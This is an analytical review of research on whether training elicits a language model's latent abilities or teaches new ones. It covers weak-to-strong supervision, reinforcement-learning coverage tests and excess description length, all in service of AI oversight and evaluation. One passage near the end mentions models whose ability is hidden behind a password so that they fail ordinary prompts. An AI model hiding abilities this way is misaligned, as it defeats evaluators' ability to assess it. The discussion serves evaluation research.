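A supervisor that knows less than its student overall can still be right about some things the student gets wrong. When the student improves by training on the supervisor's labels, part of the gain could therefore be knowledge from the supervisor. Goel, Strüber and colleagues concluded in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that this knowledge contributes to the gain in addition to elicitation. Students gained most on tasks where their mistakes differed from the supervisor's. They also correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the researchers believed they could only have learned to answer from the supervisor. But this group of questions makes up only about 3% of the test, and retraining a student on correct labels might fix nearly as many of its mistakes.

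### Measuring shared mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are usually right, so raw agreement says little about how alike they are. Goel and colleagues start from an older measure, error consistency, which subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. If two models have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and their mistakes are unrelated, they should both be right or both be wrong on this share of questions:

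expected = a₁ · a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Their similarity is then

(observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose the supervisor gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and the student gets 70. If their errors were independent, we would expect them to agree on 62% of the questions, with both right on 56% and both wrong on 6%. The similarity depends on how many questions both actually get wrong.

| Questions both get wrong | Observed agreement | Similarity |
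|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −0.32 |
| 6 | 62% | 0 |
| 15 | 80% | 0.47 |

The accuracies are the same in every row, but the supervisor's potential contribution varies. The student misses 30 questions in each row, and the supervisor answers all 30 of them correctly in the first row but only 15 in the last.

The researchers' own measure, CAPA, also takes the models' confidence into account. It replaces the observed agreement with the chance that the models would give the same answer if each sampled its answer from its probabilities. If one model gives "yes" a probability of 49% and the other 51%, CAPA treats them as agreeing about half the time, while error consistency counts them as disagreeing. On the yes-or-no questions in these experiments, the refinement made little difference.

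### Similarity and gain

Four supervisors with roughly 1.5 to 3 billion parameters (Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-2) each taught three students with 7 to 9 billion (Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B). The researchers trained all 12 pairs on 15 of the language tasks that Burns and colleagues used, including science questions, reading comprehension and judging the sentiment of a text. For each task, they randomly split the training examples in half. The supervisor learned from correct labels on the first half, then labelled the second half for the student.

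They defined the gain as the student's accuracy after this training minus its accuracy before, when only a new classifier on top had been trained. Performance gap recovered instead compares the student with its supervisor. On average, the students' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, while the supervisors scored 79.2%.

The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, so students gained more where their mistakes were less like the supervisor's. However, a student that starts far behind its supervisor has more to gain and is likely to make different mistakes. Controlling for the accuracy gap between the two models shrank the correlation to −0.35. Similarity alone accounts for about 72% of the variation in gains, but for only about 12% of the variation that the accuracy gap leaves unexplained.

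Even the smaller correlation is less certain than it would be with 180 independent training runs. Goel and colleagues report a p-value below 0.01, but also note that similarity depends mostly on the task and varies little between model pairs, so the 12 runs on each task are not independent. If each of the 15 tasks counted as one data point, a correlation at least as strong as −0.35 would turn up by chance about one time in five. Goel and colleagues also left out three weaker supervisors after finding that training on their labels sometimes made students worse, so the result applies to supervisors that were already fairly useful.

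A correlation also can't show where the gain came from. Goel and colleagues measured similarity before the student had learned to apply its knowledge to the task. A student with a lot of latent knowledge might answer almost at random at that point. Its similarity to any supervisor would then be near zero, and elicitation could still improve it a lot. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their measure misses latent knowledge, and add that a causal test would require making a model less similar to another without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do well.

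Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, explain how differences between the models could help without any transfer of knowledge. In their example, the supervisor identifies a car's make from the complicated shape of its body, and the student identifies it from the logo. The supervisor makes mistakes because it learned about body shapes from a limited number of examples. Those mistakes have almost nothing to do with logos, so they act like random errors in the student's training and average out over many labels. In their theory, the student keeps only a fraction *d/N* of this part of the supervisor's error, where *d* is the number of dimensions the student uses and *N* is the number of labels. With 100 dimensions and 5,000 labels, that is 2%. Where the two models rely on the same features, the student inherits the error. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a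 similar conclusion for linear models.

Later work has explored similarity further without settling this question. In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue and colleagues (2025) predicted weak-to-strong trends from the models' internal representations, without labels, in tests that included five language tasks and 52 language models. Li and Cai cite Goel and colleagues' finding as evidence that complementary strengths matter beyond accuracy. However, Li and Cai's own results for linear students imply that the overlap between supervisors' errors cannot by itself determine the gain.

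### Sorting the test questions

To separate the two possible sources of the gain, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of each student on the correct labels for the first half of the data, the same labels the supervisor had learned from. They assumed that this correct-label student showed everything elicitation could bring out. They then grouped the questions by whether the supervisor and the correct-label student each answered correctly, and measured the weakly trained student's accuracy on each group.

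| Supervisor | Correct-label student | Approximate share of test | Weakly trained student, test questions | Weakly trained student, its own training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 76% | 97.2% | 98.5% |
| Wrong | Right | 10% | 71.9% | 56.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 3% | 42.2% | 59.0% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 11% | 12.2% | 8.8% |

The accuracies are averages over the 12 model pairs, and the shares follow from the models' average accuracies. The 42.2% is a percentage of the questions in the third row, not of the whole test or of the student's gain. That row holds about 2.9% of the test, so its right answers amount to about 1.2% of all test questions, compared with about 7.2% for the second row.

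Goel and colleagues attribute success in the second row to elicitation, because the supervisor was wrong in those cases. They attribute success in the third row to the supervisor's knowledge, because the student trained on correct labels was wrong. They conclude that elicitation matters more but that the supervisor's knowledge also contributes significantly.

The same rows show how often the student followed the supervisor when the other two models disagreed. On test questions, the student gave the supervisor's answer 42.2% of the time when the supervisor was right (third row) and 28.1% of the time when the supervisor was wrong (second row). The second row contains more questions, so the wrong answers the student shared with the supervisor made up about 2.8% of the test, more than twice the 1.2% it got right in the third row.

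All three students followed Phi-2 more often than any other supervisor, both when Phi-2 was right and when it was wrong. This suggests that the choice of supervisor affects the student's answers, but the effect looks more like general imitation than selective learning of what the supervisor knew.

### Why one wrong answer does not show missing knowledge

The argument about the third row assumes that the student lacked the knowledge if its correct-label copy gave a wrong answer. But that copy comes from a single training run. Goel and colleagues found that training on the other half of the correct labels changed about 10–11% of predictions, so they attribute most of the 12.2% in the last row to chance.

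Those two percentages have different denominators. The 10–11% is a share of all predictions, while the 12.2% is a share of questions that both models got wrong. On a yes-or-no question, every changed prediction turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. If both runs are equally accurate, half the changes go each way, so about 5.25% of all questions change from wrong to right. The correct-label student gets 13.7% of questions wrong. A second run would therefore fix about

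5.25 / 13.7 ≈ 38%

of the first run's mistakes. This is close to 42.2%, and it requires no weak supervisor. The rate could be even higher in the third row, where the questions are probably easier because the supervisor got them right.

The estimate is rough because the published rate of changed predictions covers supervisors as well as students, and the larger students may be more stable. If only 8% of their predictions changed, a second run would fix about 29% of their mistakes, which would leave more for the supervisor's knowledge to explain.

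The difference between the third and fourth rows (42.2% and 12.2%) suggests that the supervisor's labels had some influence, but some of it could come from the supervisor's errors lowering the student's accuracy in the fourth row. Over both rows, the weakly trained student corrected about 18% of the correct-label student's mistakes, roughly half the 38% estimated for an ordinary second run.

*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) measured how much repeated runs differ on individual questions. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller language model, five times on each task, changing only the random seed, which controls chance elements of training. Five of the tasks also appear in the weak-to-strong study, and the table shows the four that the researchers scored by accuracy. The last column is calculated from the other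 two.

| Task | Average accuracy | Both of two runs right | One run's mistakes that another fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 85.1% | 82.4% | 17% |
| SST2 (whether a film review is positive) | 95.7% | 94.6% | 27% |
| WiC (whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences) | 68.4% | 58.0% | 33% |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 79.0% | 67.1% | 57% |

The MultiRC figure is probably unusually high, because accuracy on that task varied so much between seeds that at least one run may have failed. The BoolQ figure is low enough that chance would explain less than half of a 42.2% success rate. So the baseline has to come from the same models and tasks as the weak-to-strong experiment.

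Goel and colleagues already trained the second correct-label students when they measured changed predictions. Scoring those students on the third row would provide the missing baseline. If they also got about 42% right, the row would be no evidence of knowledge from the supervisor, whereas a score of only 15% would make the case for such knowledge much stronger. The students' scores on these questions before any weak-to-strong training would also help, since a question they could already answer adds nothing to their gain.

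Each student had four supervisors, so another control would compare a student taught by Gemma with one taught by Phi-2 on the questions that Phi-2 got right and the correct-label student got wrong. If the student taught by Gemma did as well, the knowledge would not have to come from Phi-2 in particular.

With more runs, researchers could focus on questions that nearly every correct-label student misses. Even those misses might not mean the model lacks the knowledge, because every run would share the weaknesses of the same training method. The study used low-rank adapters, which train a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, so full fine-tuning might bring out more of what the model knows.

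Sampling the base model could help too, but coverage, which counts a question as solved if any sample is right, is useless when there are only two possible answers, because five random guesses include the right one about 97% of the time. Researchers would need to ask each question with many wordings and prompts and check whether the model consistently favours the right answer. If it does, it probably had the knowledge, whatever its fine-tuned copy answered. If its accuracy stays near 50%, it may lack the knowledge, or the prompts may have failed to bring it out.

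None of the later studies described here repeats the item-level table with any of these controls.

### The strong ceiling as an upper limit

Goel and colleagues argue that the usual strong ceiling is too low, because a student could combine its own knowledge with the supervisor's. Counting a question as answerable if either the supervisor or the student trained on correct labels gets it right raises the ceiling from 86.3% to 89.2%.

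Those extra 2.9 points may not come from knowledge that only the supervisor had. By the estimate above, a second correct-label run would add about 5 points if a question counted as within reach when either run got it right. The second run would add more than the supervisor if at least about 5.8% of the student's predictions changed between runs. Neither combined figure is a realistic target, because reaching it would require knowing which model's answer to use on every question.

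The strong ceiling can underestimate what the student already knew, because one run with one training method may not bring out all of that knowledge, so it is not an upper bound on elicitation. It can also overestimate what the student knew, because correct labels can teach the student something new.

Some students have passed it. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had a weak model answer each mathematics problem ten times and kept only the problems with consistent answers. They fine-tuned a strong model on those answers, then used it to answer the discarded problems. Finally, they trained a fresh copy of the strong model on the consistent answers from both stages.

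With Llama 3 8B Instruct supervising Llama 3 70B, this method recovered 120.5% of the performance gap on GSM8K and 121.3% on MATH. With DeepSeek models, it recovered 90.0% and 126.8%. In the three cases above 100%, the student beat the ceiling by only 10 to 15 problems, out of 1,319 on GSM8K or 500 on MATH. These were also the best results across several filtering thresholds, and selecting the best favours lucky scores.

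The results still show that strong models can reach the ceiling without correct labels. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* reports a similar near-tie for models that predict human preferences. When the test data resembled the training data, its best weak-to-strong method averaged 0.11 points above models trained on correct labels. Passing the ceiling doesn't show where the extra knowledge came from. Shi and colleagues' supervisors had already been through instruction training that the strong base models lacked, so they may have taught those models something. They may also have written solutions that were easier to learn from than the reference ones.

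### Questions with easy and hard patterns

A student might also learn something that neither model could use at the start. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, attribute weak-to-strong gains to training examples that contain both an easy pattern, which the supervisor can use, and a hard one, which only the student can learn.

The small network that Oh and colleagues studied learned hard patterns in the same way, from examples that also contained easy ones. In film reviews, the easy pattern might be a word such as "terrible" and the hard one a remark such as "I want my two hours back". Reviews with only the hard pattern are little help in training, because the supervisor's labels for them are unreliable. Learning the hard pattern therefore depends on the number of examples with both patterns, which Shin and colleagues call the overlap,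 and not on the total number of labels.

To test this, they used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B on 19 language datasets. They classed an example as hard-only if the supervisor had low confidence in its answer. They treated the remaining examples as containing both patterns if their features resembled those of the hard-only ones. The student generally became more accurate as they raised the share of these examples in the training data. It could do worse than its supervisor when there were too few, and it came close to the strong ceiling when there were enough.

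Some of the improvement in this comparison could come from more accurate labels alone. Examples that contain an easy pattern tend to be labeled more accurately, so replacing hard-only examples with overlapping ones also removes many wrong labels from the training data. In a simulation where Shin and colleagues controlled the patterns directly, the gains came mainly on examples with only the hard pattern, as their account predicts.

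Shi and colleagues' results also suggest that accurate labels are not enough. Stricter filtering made the supervisor's answers more accurate, but beyond a certain point the student got worse. By then, the average difficulty of the training problems had fallen from 3.48 to as low as 2.66 on a five-level scale, and some topics had largely disappeared.

The overlap account gives little support to the idea that students absorb knowledge only the supervisor had. The supervisor provides correct labels, but the student improves by learning a pattern the supervisor cannot use. The student's gains should therefore appear mostly on questions the supervisor gets wrong, the second row of Goel and colleagues' table.

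This is also a problem for that row, where Goel and colleagues argue that success can only come from elicitation. A student could also have learned the hard pattern during training. Oh and colleagues studied a network that started from random weights and still learned the hard pattern when given enough data. Its test accuracy stayed close to the supervisor's with 75 weakly labelled examples and exceeded it with 2,000.

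Elicitation is the more likely explanation in the language-model experiments. Shin and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on Llama's frozen features, so any hard pattern it used must already have been in those features. The student still had to learn from the labels how the pattern related to the task.

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) describes a model in which the student draws on both sources. It learns the task's easy features from the supervisor and relies on its own pretraining for hard features that the supervisor cannot capture. Awano and Suzuki point out that this analysis assumes the student already knows the hard feature exactly and follows only one step of training. The analysis shows that the two kinds of knowledge can combine, but not how much each contributes in a real language model.

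## What each test measures and which deserves priority

In each of the six cases, two or more tests led to different verdicts. The table lists the question each test can be used to answer, which is usually narrower than whether fine-tuning elicited the ability or taught it.

| Case | Test | Verdict | Question the test can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics | Right answers in many attempts | Elicitation | Can the base model reach the right answer at all? |
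| | Right answers with sound reasoning | New learning | Can it get there by valid reasoning? |
| Gained and lost questions | Total coverage | Elicitation | Does the trained model solve more questions overall? |
| | Count of gained questions | Some new learning | Which questions came within reach? |
| Factory puzzles | Complete programs in 128 attempts | New learning | Can the base model finish the task? |
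| | Partly correct programs | Elicitation | Can it do parts of the task? |
| Inside a small model | Steering the base model | Elicitation | Can a fixed change in activations reproduce the gain? |
| | Right answers in any format after longer training | Some new learning | Did the model improve at more than formatting? |
| Training on weak labels | Probe before training | Elicitation | Can a classifier read the answer from the unchanged student? |
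| | Probe after training | New learning | Did the answer become easier to read? |
| | Learning curve | Elicitation, then learning of mistakes | How do the student's own answers change? |
| Source of weak-to-strong gains | Questions the supervisor got wrong | Elicitation | Can the student succeed without the supervisor's help? |
| | Questions the correct-label student got wrong | Knowledge from the supervisor | Can it succeed where a copy trained on correct labels failed? |

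### Why the tests disagree

Two of the conflicts come mostly from treating different questions as one. On the factory puzzles, the base model could write partly correct programs but no complete one in 128 attempts. These findings conflict only if writing a whole program and writing parts of one count as the same ability. In weak-to-strong training, a probe measures what a classifier can read from the student's activations, while the learning curve measures what the student answers. The right answer can become easier to read from the activations while the student's answers get worse.

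Whether an ability looks elicited or taught can also depend on how many attempts the base model gets. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) sampled the base model on the 29 grade-school problems that training had fixed. It solved 23.5% of them with one attempt, 60% with four, 91% with 16 and all of them with 64. With only four attempts, about 12 of the 29 would have looked newly learned.

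Two models given the same number of attempts can generate different amounts of text. In the AIME experiments in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, the trained model's responses averaged 6,504 tokens and the base model's 3,248. The two models tied at 256 attempts, but the trained model generated about twice as much text. With the same amount of text, the base model would have had about 512 attempts and probably a lead. For ProRL, the same correction would favor the trained model, because training shortened its responses to mathematics problems by more than a third.

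Much of the dispute over gained and lost questions arose because totals combined the gains and losses. A total can stay level or fall even when the model has learned something new, but a list of gained questions will include some that appear only because of sampling noise.

Faulty scoring can bias the conclusion towards either elicitation or teaching. In contest mathematics, marking only the final answer gives the base model credit for correct guesses, which makes elicitation look more likely. In the Fixed-SAE Track experiments, the strict score required a particular answer format. This made the base model look less capable than it was, so a change in formatting could be mistaken for a new ability.

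Some uncertainty would remain even with matched budgets and careful scoring. Nobody knows how often the judge accepted flawed solutions from DAPO-Qwen-32B, or how many of the correct-label student's mistakes a second student trained the same way would have avoided by chance. These are gaps in the evidence that a better definition of elicitation would not fill.

### Accessible support and its four regimes

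Better definitions could still settle some of the other disagreements. Li and Liu define elicitation as reweighting within a model's accessible support, which is what the model can produce in practice within a stated budget. They say training creates a capability if it changes the accessible support. They distinguish four regimes.

| Regime | The base model before training | What improvement requires |
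|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Already produces the behaviour reliably | Examples or preferences that stabilise it |
| Tail reweighting | Produces it rarely, but often enough to appear in repeated sampling | A signal that picks out the rare successes |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Seldom gets through the chain of unlikely steps that leads to it | Search, rewards for partial progress, tools or another change in how the model produces attempts |
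| Unsupported | Gives it no probability | New information, or a different model or learning process |

Graph colouring in the ProRL retest is a clear example of tail reweighting, because the base model already solved the puzzles occasionally and training made success nearly certain. The factory puzzles fit barrier-crossing discovery, because training stalled until the researchers rewarded partial progress.

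Tail reweighting is easy to mistake for the creation of a new skill because its effect depends heavily on β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the base model. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. By Li and Liu's formula for ideal reweighting, training would raise its success rate to about 1.5% with β at 0.2 and 69% with β at 0.1. The first run would seem to have done almost nothing and the second to have created a skill, although both only reweight solutions the base model could already produce.

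Whether a gain counts as elicitation or teaching depends on the sampling budget, because a larger budget expands the base model's accessible support. Suppose the base model solves a problem on 0.1% of its attempts and the trained model solves it on half. A researcher who draws 128 samples from the base model has only a 12% chance of seeing a success, and will probably conclude that training created the ability. With 1,024 samples the chance is 64%, and with 16,384 a success is practically certain, so the researcher would classify the same training run as elicitation. Li and Liu accept this consequence, describing a model's reach as relative to its sampling method, the scoring and the computing budget. They want researchers to specify the mechanism behind a gain as well as its size.

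Researchers can't use Li and Liu's definition to decide which budget to choose. Li and Liu call accessible support a diagnostic concept and say it has no unique estimator. The distinction between tail reweighting and barrier-crossing discovery also depends on the budget. If the base model completes a 20-step task once in a million attempts, the task lies behind a barrier at a budget of 128 attempts but in the tail at a budget of ten million.

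The definition also fits weak-to-strong training badly. Most of those tasks are yes-or-no questions, and the base student can produce either answer. Every individual right answer is therefore within its accessible support, so every gain would count as elicitation. To distinguish elicitation from teaching, researchers would have to define the behaviour as answering a whole class of questions correctly, and then decide how wide the class should be.

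### Excess description length

Excess description length avoids the choice of a sampling budget by measuring how much a model has to absorb from its training data. Donoway and colleagues define it as

excess = Σ (ℓᵢ − L)

where ℓᵢ is the model's error on training example *i* just before it trains on that example, and L is the finished model's average error on new examples. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave the correct label. In base 2 the unit is the bit. A label costs 1 bit if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 0.1 bit if the model gave it about 93%.

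Two models could both start at 1 bit per label and end at 0.1 bit, with one dropping after 10 examples and the other after 1,000. The first would have an excess of 10 × 0.9 = 9 bits, and the second 1,000 × 0.9 = 900 bits. Comparing scores before and after training would show no difference between them.

Donoway and colleagues explain the measure through a message between two people. Both have the same base model and the same 2,000 training questions, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the labels one at a time, and both people train their copies of the model on each label as it arrives. A label that the model predicts well takes few bits to send. The whole message takes 209 bits for the fast learner and 1,100 for the slow learner. Once training is finished, sending another 2,000 labels of the same kind would take 200 bits with either model. Subtracting those 200 bits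 leaves 9 for the fast learner and 900 for the slow learner, which is the information that training used to improve each model's predictions.

Random labels are a useful check on the measure. A model may memorise them, but memorising them doesn't help it predict new ones, so the excess should be close to zero. Donoway and colleagues report that the excess fell to near zero when they shuffled the labels.

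They also report a difference in capacity, from experiments on models with up to 14 billion parameters. When they trained only a small set of added parameters, performance fell behind full fine-tuning once the excess passed a threshold, which was roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter in elicitation and above 1 bit in teaching.

For someone who evaluates dangerous abilities, the amount of information may matter more than whether the model strictly "had" the ability.

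However, a small excess does not prove that the model already had the ability, because new knowledge that is quick to learn also produces a small excess. A random ten-digit telephone number contains only about 33 bits, but the model could not have known it beforehand. If the model memorised the number after one example, the excess per example would also fall as the training set grew, which is the pattern Donoway and colleagues associate with elicitation.

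The excess also depends on the training method. A different learning rate can change it for the same model and data, so comparisons require a fixed method. Learning an answer format also adds to the excess, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't apply to the four reinforcement learning cases. It could apply to weak-to-strong training, but the result would depend on the test labels. If they come from the supervisor, the supervisor's regular mistakes count as useful information, because a student that learns them predicts the labels better. Testing on correct labels would avoid this problem, but the theory's guarantees hold only when training and test labels come from the same source.

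The two standards could disagree about a single model. The factory puzzles were outside the base model's accessible support at 128 attempts, so the gain counts as creation under Li and Liu's definition. Researchers could fine-tune the same base model on correct factory programs and measure the excess. If it learned to solve new puzzles from only a handful of programs, the pattern would look like elicitation, even though the base model had almost never shown the ability.

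### Which test to trust for which purpose

Researchers who want to know what a model could do before fine-tuning should give priority to a large sample of answers from the base model, with a sampling budget fixed in advance. A valid solution in that sample is direct evidence that the model can reach one. The other tests need more interpretation, because a probe can learn the task itself, steering can add information, and average perplexity can be low even when one step is improbable. When sampling, researchers should check the reasoning where guessing is easy, accept right answers in any format, and try prompts with worked examples.

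The most serious objection is that failure in such a sample is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. Models with an ability hidden behind a password, like those in *The Elicitation Game*, can fail under every ordinary prompt and succeed as soon as the prompt contains the password, so taking more samples under the wrong prompt would not settle the matter. When the base model fails, a sensible next step is to fine-tune it briefly on a few correct examples, although fast improvement would not show whether the training elicited the ability or taught it, as in the telephone number example.

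Sampling is also a weaker guide to what training contributed, because the base and trained models may tie even when training added something. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, they tied at 256 attempts, each solving about 61% of the problems. When the base model wrote the solutions and the trained model's token replaced its own wherever the two disagreed, the combination solved 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model is probably real, with a 95% interval of 0.8 to 11.0 points, but its lead over the base model is less certain because that interval just includes zero.

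The trained model's choices were therefore more useful than its own coverage suggested, possibly because the combination kept more of the base model's variety. The experiment doesn't show that training created new solutions, and the researchers don't claim it does, but it is a strong reason not to conclude from a tie in coverage that training added nothing.

For practical value, accuracy on one attempt should come first. Yue and colleagues state that they use pass@k to study the limits of reasoning, not to assess practical usefulness. Most people who ask a model a question have no way to pick the one right answer out of 256. Taking the most common answer, which the same AIME experiments also include, is a more realistic way to use several attempts.

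| How the answer is chosen | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 10.0% | 19.3% |
| Most common answer among 16 | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Any right answer among 16 | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| Any right answer among 256 (separate run) | 61.6% | 61.4% |

Voting helped both models by about the same amount and left the trained model nine points ahead. The base model catches up only for someone who can recognise a right answer, such as a programmer with a good set of tests. Someone trying to misuse a model may also be satisfied with one success in hundreds of attempts. For both people, accuracy on one attempt understates how useful the base model is.

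Even so, an automatic checker doesn't always make the base model the better choice. In the larger AIME run, the base model needed four attempts to reach 20.8%, close to the trained model's 19.8% on one. Based on average response lengths, that is about 13,000 tokens for the base model and 6,500 for the trained model. At 256 attempts the advantage reverses, and the base model gets the same coverage with half as many tokens. The practical measure is how much computation and checking it takes to get a correct answer that the user can identify. Accuracy on one attempt is a good substitute for that measure only when checking takes a lot of work.

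Controlled tasks and interventions deserve the most weight in deciding whether a kind of training can add an ability at all, because the researchers know what the model had learned beforehand. Examples are the tests with the artificial language of 20 letters and Donoway and colleagues' experiments on teaching a skill first.

Controlled tasks, however, may not resemble ordinary training. A result from a small model and an artificial language proves that reinforcement learning *can* build a new procedure, but not that it did so in DAPO-Qwen-32B. Researchers also choose tasks where an effect is likely to be visible. They should therefore use controlled tasks to determine what is possible, but claims about a particular released model still need tests on that model.

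Interventions on ordinary models can narrow this gap by testing one explanation at a time. For example, the gains from reinforcement learning may come merely from making a model give its most likely responses more often. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* tested this with power sampling, which makes likely responses even more likely by raising the probability of each whole response to the fourth power. On MATH-500, power sampling recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain for three pairs of models. On AIME problems, it was no better overall than always taking the base model's most likely next token.

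Committing to favoured responses therefore explains only a small part of the gain, at least with this sampler, which often failed to finish long solutions. But the result isn't evidence against reweighting in Li and Liu's sense. Rewards favour correct solutions, including some that are unlikely under the base model, while power sampling favours responses that are already likely, whether or not they are correct.

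Evidence from internal features needs similar care. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 features that were barely active at early checkpoints but became important for reasoning by the end of training. The paper treats them as evidence that reinforcement learning built new reasoning behaviours from scratch. Du and colleagues, by contrast, mostly found stronger versions of existing formatting features and concluded that training elicits existing abilities.

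A feature can be inactive because the model seldom writes text that activates it. For example, a feature that responds to checking an earlier step will look new in any model that has just begun to check its work. Researchers could test for this by having the base model process the trained model's solutions. If the 13 features became active, the base model already had them; if not, the case that they are new would be much stronger.

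### Why researchers weigh the tests differently

Part of the disagreement is about how many attempts a base model can be given before a correct answer no longer shows that it already had the ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution given an astronomically large number of attempts, but they regard 128 or 1,024 as realistic because researchers have the resources to run that many. When The Decoder, a technology news site, covered the study, Yang Yue, who led it, maintained that reinforcement learning of this kind doesn't let a model solve problems that its base model can't. Someone who expects a useful ability to appear within a few attempts could accept all of Yue's data and still say that the trained model had gained an ability.

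Others start from a success rate of exactly zero. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the debate, cites a result by Davis and Recht that a family of training algorithms can make no progress if the base model never generates a correct answer. The survey treats this as proof that the base model's latent ability limits what such training can achieve. The result matters for problems with all-or-nothing rewards, but it doesn't apply to a model that succeeds even once in a million attempts. Partial credit and practice on related problems also don't require the model to solve the hard problem at the start.

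Researchers also disagree about whether combining known steps counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that it does, because training improves sub-tasks the model can already solve and so builds complex reasoning paths that the base model lacked. People who think of an ability as a set of methods will call the same process elicitation, because the base model already had every step.

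Li and Liu offer a compromise that probably won't fully satisfy either side. If the complete path was out of reach, they count the ability as created, but they credit the whole system, including any search, partial rewards or tools that exposed the path, rather than reinforcement learning alone. This fits the factory puzzles well, where the same algorithm failed with one reward and succeeded with another.

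In practice, whether a model can complete a whole task often matters more than whether it can do each step. A model that can do each step of a cyberattack but never completes one is less dangerous than a model that does. But the individual steps are more useful for predicting what the next round of training will do, because a model that can already do them may need only practice in combining them.

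Game-playing systems have raised both sides' expectations of reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues start from the common belief that it will help language models find new strategies by exploring, as it did for programs playing Go and Atari games. By that standard, a trained model that solves no more problems than its base model is disappointing. Yue and colleagues suggest that language offers too many possible responses to explore well, and that models may need to interact with an environment over many turns.

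A Go program trained from scratch starts by playing at random, so it has no earlier skill to elicit. Yet random play has a small chance of producing any legal game, including a brilliant one. Nobody would say that the untrained program could already play Go, which is a good reason to limit the number of attempts in any definition of existing ability.

Self-play in games also differs from training a language model on right answers in how often it produces a reward. A program that plays against an equally strong copy of itself wins about half its games (ignoring draws), however weak it is. It would lose every game in a group of eight only about 0.4% of the time. A language model facing a hard mathematics problem may fail every attempt in nearly every group and learn nothing from those groups. So the success of self-play in games is weak evidence about what rewards for right answers can do on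 problems far beyond a model's present level.

Wen and colleagues draw a different lesson from Go. Every legal move in Go is valid, so a program only has to win. In mathematics, a model can reach the right answer through invalid reasoning, and Wen and colleagues think the main achievement of reinforcement learning is making sound reasoning more common. In their view, a test that ignores the reasoning misses this improvement, even if the trained model solves no additional problems.

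Practical aims explain much of the remaining disagreement. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whose comments The Decoder also reported, welcomed the finding that training reduces variety but makes a model more effective on a single attempt. He was less willing to infer general limits from it because the models had trained only on two narrow sets of mathematics problems, which he called "not great for showing the fundamental limits of RL training". This was true of the SimpleRL-Zoo models, which supplied most of the mathematics results, but not of every model in the study. Yue agreed that supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning could improve the results.

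Someone who designs training algorithms may care most about how much accuracy could still improve. When Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, the trained models' accuracy on one attempt was more than 40 points below the base model's coverage at 256 attempts. If that coverage reflects real ability, better elicitation could still bring large gains without new learning. Wen and colleagues want tools that check reasoning efficiently and reliably, so they have more reason to care about how a model reached its answer.

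The AI proofs of long-open mathematical problems in 2026 have made the question more pressing. The proofs are new to people, but they don't show which stage of training supplied the ability to find them. Pretraining may have supplied the methods, reinforcement learning may have made long chains of steps reliable, and a large search may have found a combination that the model rarely produces. To separate these contributions, researchers would have to give the base model the same problems, tools and computing budget as the finished system. Proof-checking software would make lucky guesses almost impossible, so a success by the base model would be unusually clear evidence of elicitation.
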